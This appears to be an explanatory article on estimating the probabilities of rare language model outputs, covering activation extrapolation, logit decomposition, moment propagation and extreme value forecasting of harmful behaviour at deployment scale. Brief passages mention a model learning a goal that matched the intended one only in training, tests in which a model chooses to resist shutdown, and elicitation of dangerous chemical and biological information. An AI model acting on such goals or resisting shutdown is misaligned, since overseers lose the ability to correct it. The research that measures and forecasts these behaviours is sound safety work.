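# Estimating rare language model outputs by fitting activation distributions and propagating moments

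## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model gives a precisely defined output that is too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. For example, a small language model might choose the word "tree" on one input in a billion. A hundred thousand runs would almost certainly not produce it, but the model's weights and the way its inputs are generated still determine its exact frequency.

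*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formulated the problem in a way that later work on language models has mostly kept. Wu and Hilton, who both worked at the Alignment Research Center, presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### The problem and the limit of sampling

The formal statement needs three things. An input distribution D gives the probability of every possible input x. A model M turns an input into an output M(x). A yes/no property C equals 1 when the output has the feature of interest and 0 when it does not. The quantity to estimate is

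p = Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn at random from D.

The property has to be something a computer can evaluate, but this could include a judgment made by another language model. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could qualify. A second language model would receive the output with a fixed question about bugs, and C would be 1 if its reply ended in "yes".

The obvious way to estimate p is naive sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, which draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each, and reports k/n, where k is the number of hits (runs in which C equals 1). This estimate is right on average, but its relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. An error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred expected hits. The table shows what n = 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs yield for events of different rarity.

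| True probability | Expected hits in 65,536 runs | Chance of no hit at all | Runs needed for about 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 99.993% | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000000066 | 99.99999% | 10¹⁴ |

In n = 65,536 samples, the count will almost surely be zero whether an event's probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so the count alone can't distinguish the two. A count of zero makes any probability above roughly 3/n, here about 1 in 22,000, implausible, but it doesn't narrow the range below that. If a one-in-a-billion event did occur once in the sample, the estimate would be 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high.

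### Why such rare events matter

One reason to estimate very small probabilities is that deployed models answer far more queries than evaluations contain. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ per message occurs about 2,500 times a day. If the probability is 10⁻⁹ and messages are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in a day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(2.5 billion), or about 92%. A test of a thousand queries would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

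The other reason is distribution shift, meaning that a model's inputs in use differ from those in its training and testing. Users may search for inputs that make it misbehave, or the model may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) called shift the main reason for interest in tiny probabilities, because a failure that is nearly absent under one distribution can be common under another. Jones and colleagues treat the two reasons separately, and an estimate's usefulness depends on which one applies. The argument from scale requires an accurate p under the distribution that users produce, but for distribution shift even a rough estimate under a deliberately broad D could be useful as a sign that the failure exists, including when no search would find an input that triggers it.

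### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or fragments of code from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and transforms the result. The vector at a given layer is called an activation, and the number of entries in it is the model's width.

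Most of what follows concerns the last activation, the vector from which the model computes its next token. The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Software usually turns the logits into probabilities and samples the next token from them. It first divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. At temperature 0, the limiting case, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. The same input then always gives the same output, so the only randomness comes from sampling the input.

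Some researchers instead hold the prompt fixed and ask how often random generation leads to a rare response. Liu and colleagues do this, as do Dorman, Gillman and colleagues in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). The latter describe the same obstacle for whole completions, where an empirical estimate of a sufficiently rare event almost certainly comes out as zero. The two arrangements are equivalent in principle because, as Hilton remarked in answer to a question, the random numbers used in generation can be counted as part of the input, but they call for different algorithms in practice.

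Wu and Hilton take the simplest possible event. They pick a target token t, and C equals 1 when t has the highest logit. The logit margin is a convenient way to express this:

margin = (logit of t) − (highest logit of any other token).

The model outputs t exactly when the margin is positive. Since the logits depend on the input only through the last activation, this event is also a condition on that vector, which is how *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) expresses it. The activations for which t has the highest logit form the acceptance region, so the probability of the target token is the probability that an activation lands in that region. Methods can therefore model activations, which are lists of real numbers, instead of text.

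### Gaussians, means and covariances

These methods start with the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is determined by its mean and variance. The mean is the average value, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, measures the typical spread. The tails, the far ends of the curve, thin out very fast. A Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time, by more than three about once in 740 draws, by more than six about once in a billion, and by more than just over seven about once in a trillion.

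Suppose the logit margin were Gaussian and we fitted a Gaussian to 65,536 runs. We could estimate its mean to within about 1/256 of a standard deviation, and its spread about as precisely. That is enough to tell a mean six standard deviations below zero from one seven below, and so to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, which counting could not do. But only about two of 65,536 Gaussian draws lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. The fit therefore uses samples from the middle of the curve to estimate a probability far out in the tail, where there are no samples to check the assumed shape.

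An activation has many entries, so its distribution needs more description. The mean becomes a vector with one average per entry. The covariance of two entries is the average product of their deviations from their respective means:

Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = E((aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ)),

where E stands for the average over inputs and μᵢ for the mean of entry i. It is positive if the two entries tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The covariance of an entry with itself is its variance. For an activation of width 512 there are 512 means and 131,328 distinct variances and covariances, and together they determine a Gaussian over the whole vector completely. They do not determine other distributions, which may share the same means and covariances and still differ greatly in the tails.

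### The test setting of Wu and Hilton

To check an estimate of a tiny probability, one needs the true value. Wu and Hilton obtained it by brute force, using models small enough to run billions of times. Parulekar and Liu later reused Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

The models are three transformers with one, two and four layers, published by Nanda and Bloom in 2022. Each has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They were trained on C4, a large collection of web text, and CodeParrot, a collection of Python code.

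Wu and Hilton ran each model on eight input distributions. Every one of them has a fixed length and its own list of token probabilities for each position, and the positions are independent, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three examples give the flavour:

- "hex" consists of 33 tokens made up only of hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), weighted by their frequency in long random hexadecimal strings.
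- "caps" starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and an opening quotation mark, and continues with tokens of capital letters or punctuation, for 21 tokens in all.
- "icl", short for in-context learning, follows the pattern "A for …, R for …, C for …", with a random word beginning with the right letter in each gap. It ends on a random letter and the word "for", which leaves the model to supply the next word.

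The other five consist of English tokens, Spanish tokens, capitalised words from Python code, and two variants of general Python text, one that always ends with a colon and one that always starts with "if". Most of these inputs are gibberish because their tokens are independent. Wu and Hilton chose independent tokens partly because their importance sampling methods, the main competitors to the methods covered here, rely on that independence or are easier to run with it. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is common, then reweights the results. Methods that fit a distribution to activations do not need independent tokens.

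For each of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two combinations had fewer than 256 such tokens ("hex" had 159 on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model), so they used them all. This gave 5,926 test cases in total.

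The reference values come from naive sampling, and the smallest are imprecise. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a reference value of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four expected hits, giving a relative standard error of about 48%. At 10⁻⁵ there are about 43,000 hits and the error is about 0.5%. The selection probably adds a small bias, because a token needed at least five hits to be included in the test, and some will have reached that number by luck. An estimate that is off from a 10⁻⁹ reference by a factor of 1.5 may therefore be correct, but one that is off by a factor of 100 is certainly wrong.

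Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ calls to the model, compared with 2³² for the reference. Wu and Hilton set the budget this low so that naive sampling would almost never produce a positive estimate. That holds for most of the range, but at the upper end, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has close to an even chance of appearing at least once, as the table shows. To avoid tuning the methods to the test, they developed them on four of the input distributions and used the other four only when the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets of four.

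### Two ways to avoid waiting for the event

Wu and Hilton propose activation extrapolation as an alternative to searching for inputs. The researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs from D, records the last activation or the logits of each run, fits a probability distribution to these records, and calculates the probability of the target token under the fitted distribution. The model still runs tens of thousands of times, as in naive sampling, but the target token need not be the top-ranked token in any run. The same runs can also be used for every target token, whereas Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods need a new set for each. The drawback is that the estimate for the tail depends on the kind of distribution the researcher chose to fit.

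Moment propagation starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the model on samples. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a theoretical essay from September 2024, describes the general scheme. It approximates the activations at each layer with a distribution from a family that is simple enough to work with, such as Gaussians. At each layer, it chooses the member of the family that best fits the result of passing the previous layer's distribution through that layer. It then calculates the probability of the event from the distribution at the output.

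*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu's 2025 undergraduate thesis, uses a toy network to illustrate how calculating a probability differs from sampling. The network has a single input x, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It outputs x − 10 if x is greater than 10, and zero otherwise. The output is nonzero with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so no feasible number of runs would distinguish this network from one that always returns zero. But anyone who knows the rule and the distribution of x can calculate the probability in one line.

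Real networks apply thousands of such operations in succession, and the distributions soon stop being exactly Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks higher cumulants as well as means and covariances. Higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The evidence for moment propagation comes mostly from networks of this kind, and the evidence for activation extrapolation from the three small trained transformers.

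## Fitting a Gaussian to the logit margin

Gaussian logit difference (GLD), the simplest form of activation extrapolation, reduces each run of the model to one number, the logit margin. It fits a Gaussian to the margins of sampled inputs and calculates how much of that Gaussian lies above zero. Wu and Hilton introduced GLD as a baseline for their more elaborate methods.

### The estimate and its calibration

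For a target token t, the plain version of the method has three steps:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the margin for each.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the recorded margins.
3. Report the probability that a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation is positive:

Pr(N(μ, σ²) > 0) = Φ(μ/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For a rare token, μ is negative, and |μ|/σ is how many standard deviations above average an input's margin has to be to produce the token.

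Wu and Hilton did not score this plain estimate. They used a formula with four adjustable parameters:

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c.

The formula resembles the Gaussian tail because a Gaussian's probability of exceeding its mean by z standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). With a = 1/√2, b = −2.6 and the other two parameters at zero, the formula stays within 20% of the exact Gaussian value for probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. Changing a rescales the number of standard deviations, and changing b multiplies the exponential term by the same factor for every token. A positive ε keeps the estimate from falling to nearly zero when σ is very small, and c sets a floor on the estimate.

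Wu and Hilton chose the four values separately for each input distribution, to minimise the error on target tokens of known probability. They left out each token in turn and fitted the values on the rest, so that no token was scored with values fitted to it.

Parulekar and Liu object that this calibration requires the true probabilities of rare tokens, which nobody would have for a deployed model. It can also hide errors in the Gaussian assumption. If the plain estimate were a thousand times too low for every token, b would correct it, and if the real tail thinned out more slowly than a Gaussian's, a smaller a would correct part of the error. The test therefore shows how well μ and σ predict the relative rarity of tokens given the right scale, but not how far off the plain estimate would be.

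Wu and Hilton found that even with this help, GLD was "barely better" than a constant guess (the best single number for all the target tokens of an input distribution). Its average loss was only 3 to 5% lower. The formula reduces to a constant when a is zero, so the mean and standard deviation of the margin added almost nothing.

### Sensitivity to the fitted parameters

Suppose the margin has mean −10 and standard deviation 2. Zero is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Raising the standard deviation by 10%, to 2.2, puts zero only 4.55 standard deviations above the mean and increases the estimate almost tenfold, to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Lowering it by 10%, to 1.8, reduces the estimate about twentyfold.

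The reason is that the number of standard deviations enters the exponent as a square. Write z = |μ|/σ. For large z the tail probability is approximately

p ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)), so ln p ≈ −z²/2 − ln z − ln √(2π).

Differentiating with respect to ln σ, and using the fact that z falls by 1% when σ rises by 1%, gives

d ln p / d ln σ ≈ z² + 1.

At five standard deviations, a 1% error in σ thus changes p by about 26%. The derivative is not accurate for a 10% error, so we use the formula for p instead. Overestimating σ by 10% lowers z² from 25 to 20.7, which multiplies p by e^2.17, or 8.8. The smaller z in the denominator adds a factor of 1.1, so p rises roughly tenfold. The effect is larger for rarer outputs, and at six standard deviations, where p is about one in a billion, the same 10% error changes the estimate 25-fold. Errors in the mean have nearly the same effect, since p depends only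 on the ratio of μ to σ.

A non-Gaussian margin is a larger source of such errors than sampling noise, because even the exact mean and standard deviation then give the wrong tail probability. With 65,536 Gaussian margins, sampling noise would shift a five-sigma probability by only about 7%, and Wu and Hilton remark that estimating μ and σ requires far fewer samples than they used.

### Why the margin need not be Gaussian

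The margin would not be Gaussian even if the last activation were exactly Gaussian. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so each logit would be Gaussian, and so would the target's lead over any one rival token. But the margin is the target's lead over the strongest of more than 48,000 rivals, which is the smallest of these leads. The smallest of many Gaussian quantities tends to have a long lower tail and a short upper tail, and the upper tail is the one that matters here.

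Suppose a target token has two competing tokens, and its logit leads over them are independent Gaussians, each with a mean three standard deviations below zero. The target has the highest logit only if both leads are positive, which has probability 0.00135², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. A Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the smaller lead gives 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, about four times the true probability.

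With exactly Gaussian activations, this error could make the plain GLD estimate much too high but never noticeably too low. Paouris and Valettas (2016), in *A Gaussian small deviation inequality for convex functions*, bounded how often a convex function of a Gaussian vector falls far below its mean. The maximum of several weighted sums is convex, and so is the negated margin (the highest rival logit minus the target's). Huang, Tang and Wang (2026), in *From Cauchy to Gaussian*, found the best possible bound of this kind. At five standard deviations, their bound exceeds the plain Gaussian value by less than one part in 100,000.

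However, real activations need not be Gaussian. One common departure, which has the opposite effect, occurs when the inputs fall into groups that the model treats differently. In Wu and Hilton's "icl" prompts, a word beginning with Q is a plausible continuation for one final letter and implausible for the other 25. Suppose the margin of such a word has mean −6 after the favourable letter and −12 after the others, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases. The true probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the favourable letter. Over all inputs, the mean is −11.8 and the standard deviation is 1.9, from which GLD calculates 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This estimate is almost 5,000 times too low, even though the margin is Gaussian within each group.

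The size of both errors depends on the token. The grouping causes error for a word that fits one letter, but may not for a token that is equally unlikely everywhere. All tokens of an input distribution share the same four parameters, so the calibration cannot correct each token separately, which may be part of why GLD hardly improved on a constant. One could also replace the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution, as Parulekar and Liu do for whole activations.

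### Fitting only the extreme observations

Extreme value methods fit only the largest observations and discard the bulk of the data, which GLD relies on. Jones and colleagues applied this idea to language models to forecast deployment failures from a small evaluation. They fit the probabilities of outputs across different queries, not activations or logit margins.

For each query they compute the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. This number is informative even if no sampled response ever shows it. They convert it into a score,

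ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. A p of 10⁻¹⁰ has a score of −3.1, and a p of one half has a score of 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the top score. The values of a and b come from a line fitted by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.

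Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred scores above −3.0 and one in a thousand above −2.5. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The line through these points rises by 0.5 for each factor of ten in rarity, so it reaches −1.5 at one query in 100,000, where p is about 1%. The forecast is that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 will trigger the behaviour about once in a hundred attempts, compared with about five times in a million for the worst query in the evaluation.

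The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel, under which the probability of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−m)/s)), where m and s are its location and scale. For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x−m)/s), whose logarithm is linear in x. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel family only by analogy, since the theory does not imply that these scores belong to it. The logarithm of a language model's training loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, and drawing more queries and keeping the best one is, like training, a kind of optimisation.

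Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They usually defined the behaviour as producing one specific harmful sentence or a keyword in it, because p can then be computed from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. In a second set of tests, they used 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and measured how likely the model was under each to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. They forecast from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to sets at most three orders of magnitude larger. For comparison, they also fitted a Gaussian to all the scores, much as GLD does with margins.

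| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line (orders of magnitude) | Average error of the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a high threshold, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned answer the likelier one | 1.0 | 4.1 |

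The second and fourth rows are closest to low probability estimation, since they cover forecasts of how common a kind of input is when the evaluation contains few or none. There the Gaussian was wrong by a factor of several thousand or more, and the line by a factor of about six to eleven. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders on average. The line was too low in 34% of these cases and the Gaussian in 72%, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

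For behaviours that many different sentences can express, p has to come from repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 10,000 queries, and still found roughly straight tails. They suggested importance sampling as a way to estimate p with less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate p for 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries, then predicts the highest risk among the rest from those estimates.

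The forecast still assumes that the straight line holds for queries nobody has tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from fitting only a few points, which on average pushes a ten-point forecast upwards. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail thins out faster than the line and too low if it thins out more slowly. The third comes from a rare, risky kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation, and it always makes the forecast too low. This is the grouping problem again, and fitting only the extremes does not solve it, because the highest scores in the evaluation all come from the ordinary group. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum scored the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast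 of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Small samples can also mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was, with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 100 extreme observations per condition, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts instead of 2,000, the difference shrank about thirtyfold, to almost nothing. Zhou also found that scores confined between 0 and 1 appeared to have heavy tails, but on a logarithmic scale the tails looked close to the Gumbel type. This gives some support to stretching out probabilities before fitting them, as Jones and colleagues do, though Zhou's scores measure the toxicity of finished responses, not the chance of eliciting one.

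One could apply the same procedure to logit margins by fitting a line to the ten highest margins in the sample and extending it to zero. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Jones and colleagues tried this. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and a sample of 65,536, the line would have to extend over more than four orders of magnitude, further than any forecast that Jones and colleagues checked.

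## Recombining activation components: quadratic logit decomposition

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the other form of activation extrapolation that Wu and Hilton introduced, keeps the whole activation instead of only the logit margin. It splits every sampled activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² combinations from n activations, and some may produce the target token even if none of the original activations does.

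### From sampled activations to synthetic ones

The method has six steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation v of each.
2. Whiten the activations by computing u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is their mean and A is a matrix whose product with its own transpose, AAᵀ, equals their covariance matrix.
3. Choose a direction d for the target token, in the form of a whitened vector of length 1.
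4. Split each whitened activation into s, the distance it extends along d, and r, the remainder u − sd.
5. Combine the s of every activation i with the r of every activation j into a synthetic activation sᵢd + rⱼ.
6. Report the share of the n² synthetic activations that lie in the acceptance region.

Whitening puts all directions on the same scale. The raw entries of an activation have different variances, and many are correlated. Wu and Hilton compute A with a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factoring a covariance matrix. In effect, this handles the entries in order. It subtracts the mean from the first entry and divides by the standard deviation. From each later entry, it subtracts the mean and whatever a linear formula can predict from the earlier entries, then rescales the remainder to unit variance. The resulting 512 numbers have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations.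 Components along perpendicular directions in this space are also uncorrelated, so s is uncorrelated with every entry of r, whichever direction the researcher picks.

For example, take four whitened activations of width 2: (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). Let d point along the first coordinate, so that s is the first number and r is the second, and suppose that the model outputs the target token when both numbers exceed 1. None of the four activations meets this condition. Of the 16 ways to pair an s with an r, only the pair with s from the first activation and r from the third meets it, so QLD's estimate is 1/16.

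The word "quadratic" refers to the n² pairs of activation components, not to a quadratic function fitted to the logits. Despite its name, QLD decomposes activations rather than logits.

The Alignment Research Center's summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, describes the fitted distribution as "the sum of two independent random variables". Neither has to be Gaussian. The n observed values of s represent the distribution of s, and the n observed remainders represent the distribution of r, including any dependence among r's entries. Wu also tried replacing one part with a fitted Gaussian. This gives a positive estimate even when every synthetic activation is far from the acceptance region, but it performed worse than ordinary QLD.

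### Counting 4.3 billion pairs

Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 (2¹⁶) activations gives 2³² pairs, or about 4.3 billion. QLD does not have to check them one by one because the acceptance region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The model outputs the target token only if that token's logit is higher than those of all 48,261 other tokens. Logits are weighted sums of the activation's entries, so each comparison is a linear inequality that selects a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The acceptance region is the overlap of these half-spaces, and an overlap of half-spaces is always convex.

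For a fixed remainder r, varying s moves the synthetic activation along a straight line, which crosses a convex region in at most one interval. Each rival token sets either a minimum or a maximum for s, and s yields the target token when it lies between the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. If the highest minimum is above the lowest maximum, no value of s works with that remainder.

QLD sorts the n values of s once. For each remainder, it finds the two ends of the interval in the sorted list by binary search, which takes about 16 steps for 65,536 values because each step halves the range left to search. The number of values between the two ends is the number of hits for that remainder. The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to n log n instead of n². Finding the intervals still requires 48,261 inequalities per remainder, or about three billion in total, but Wu and Hilton report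 that running the model n times still takes the most computation.

If s and r are independent, each synthetic activation has the true probability p of landing in the acceptance region, so the expected number of hits is n²p. This is 4.3 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 43,000 for one with probability 10⁻⁵, as in the brute-force reference. Wu and Hilton chose their budget partly so that its square would cover the whole range of test probabilities.

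### How many samples the pairing saves

Independence makes the estimate right on average, but it can still be noisy. The 4.3 billion pairs are not independent draws, since each value of s and each remainder occurs in 65,536 of them. How much the pairing helps depends on how much each part contributes to producing the token. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three cases in which r is a single number, and s and r are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

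| The model outputs the target token when | Samples needed for a reliably positive estimate | For p = 10⁻⁵ | For p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s exceeds a threshold | p⁻¹ | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| s + r exceeds a threshold | p^(−1/2) | about 320 | about 32,000 |
| s + 2r exceeds a threshold | p^(−5/9) | about 600 | 100,000 |

When s alone determines whether the model outputs the token, QLD has no advantage over naive sampling, because pairing s with a different remainder r doesn't change the result. At least one run must already have a high enough s. When s and r contribute equally, QLD can combine a moderately high s from one run with a moderately high r from another, so it needs only the square root of the number of runs that naive sampling needs. A two-to-one split preserves most of this gain, but 65,536 samples are then slightly too few for a token with probability 10⁻⁹.

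The exponents follow from how far a Gaussian sample reaches. Write the condition as αs + βr > T, with α² + β² = 1. The left side is then a Gaussian with variance 1, and p is roughly exp(−T²/2). The largest of n Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln n), so the best available pair reaches about (α + β)√(2 ln n). Setting this equal to T and solving for n gives

n ≈ p^(−1/(α + β)²).

With equal weights, (α + β)² is 2, which gives the square root. It is 9/5 when the weights are in the ratio one to two, and 1 when one weight is zero.

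The expected number of hits is n²p in all three cases, but this average can be misleading. For p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 65,536 samples, it is 4.3. But if s alone determines whether a pair is a hit, there is only about one chance in 15,000 that any sampled s is high enough. If one is, all 65,536 pairs that contain it are hits, and otherwise there are none.

### The shortest accepting vector

Since r has 511 dimensions and s only one, a random direction d would leave nearly all the influence with r. Wu and Hilton reason that for an even split, d has to matter about 256 times (half the width of 512) as much as an average direction. The candidates they tried included the target token's column of the unembedding matrix, converted to whitened coordinates, and the average of the Gaussian vectors that fall in the acceptance region. They settled on the direction of the shortest accepting vector, the point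 in the acceptance region closest to the origin of the whitened space.

If whitened activations were Gaussian, the shortest accepting vector would be the most likely activation among all those that yield the target token. The origin corresponds to the average activation, and a Gaussian with zero mean, unit variance and no correlations has a density proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. This density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows.

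To find it, Wu and Hilton use repeated projection:

1. Start at the origin.
2. Pick at random one of the half-spaces that do not contain the current point, and move the point straight to the nearest place on its boundary.
3. Repeat until the point lies in all the half-spaces, up to a small tolerance.
4. Multiply the point by 0.99, which pulls it slightly towards the origin, and return to step 2.
5. After 200 projections, stop the next time the point is in the acceptance region.

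A 1967 theorem by Gubin, Polyak and Raik guarantees that projections of this kind converge to a point in all the half-spaces. The repeated shrinking makes it approximately the closest such point to the origin. The search takes a trivial share of the method's computation.

The geometry also limits the method. Let L be the length of the shortest accepting vector. Because the acceptance region is convex, every point in it extends at least L along d, so a pair can count as a hit only if its s is at least L, however favourable the remainder. Suppose that s is Gaussian and the token has probability 10⁻⁹. For an even split, s and the remainder must each contribute a factor of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, the square root of 10⁻⁹. This requires L to be about 4, because a Gaussian exceeds four standard deviations with about that probability.

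If the target had only one serious rival, the split would be as uneven as possible. The acceptance region would be a single half-space, the shortest accepting vector would be perpendicular to its boundary, and s alone would determine acceptance. This choice of d would turn any of the three conditions in the table into the first one. Any gain from pairing therefore comes from the target having to beat many rivals at once, which makes the remainder matter too. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the real condition is more complex than the single inequalities in their examples.

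### The presumption of independence

The step that turns n activations into n² is an instance of a more general rule. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe it as a default for estimating quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how the two are related, the default estimate for both happening is

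P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The estimate can be revised as soon as someone notices a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the rule in 2012, before the paper appeared. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that he used it to argue heuristically for the abc conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rule with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs. But the two events are related. For example, a prime x is almost always odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Accounting for all the known connections raises the estimate by only about 30%.

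The same reasoning fails for neighbouring numbers. It predicts just as many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such an argument account for chance variation but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection. Likewise, a QLD estimate with 43,000 hits looks precise, but the count doesn't show whether s and r are related.

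Whitening makes the covariances between s and r zero, but they are independent only if knowing one gives no information about the other, including its likely size. If the activations are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence. For other distributions, as Parulekar and Liu point out, whitening guarantees only that s and r are uncorrelated. The direction of the error from treating them as independent depends on the kind of dependence that remains.

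Recombination underestimates the probability if both parts tend to be large on the same inputs. Suppose r is again a single number and the model outputs the target token only when both s and r exceed 9. On 99% of inputs, s and r are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. On the other 1%, the whole activation is three times larger, so both have a standard deviation of 3. They are still uncorrelated because their signs vary independently. (Whitening would shrink all these numbers by 4%, which does not affect the result.) Nearly all hits come from the 1%, where each part exceeds 9 with probability 0.00135. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.00135², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Over all inputs, each part exceeds 9 with probability 0.01 × 0.00135, and QLD in effect multiplies these two probabilities, giving 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate is 100 times too low because it counts the 1% chance twice.

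QLD overestimates the probability if the two parts are never large on the same input. Suppose that s varies on half of the inputs while r is zero, and r varies on the other half while s is zero. Each part is Gaussian with variance 2 on the half where it varies, so its variance over all inputs is 1. Their product is always zero, so they are uncorrelated. If the target token requires both to exceed 5, the model never outputs it. But each part exceeds 5 on about one input in 10,000, and QLD, which combines values from different inputs, would report a probability of about 10⁻⁸. Something like this could happen in a language model if s were high only in computer code and the favourable remainders occurred only in ordinary prose. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates are mostly too high on Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

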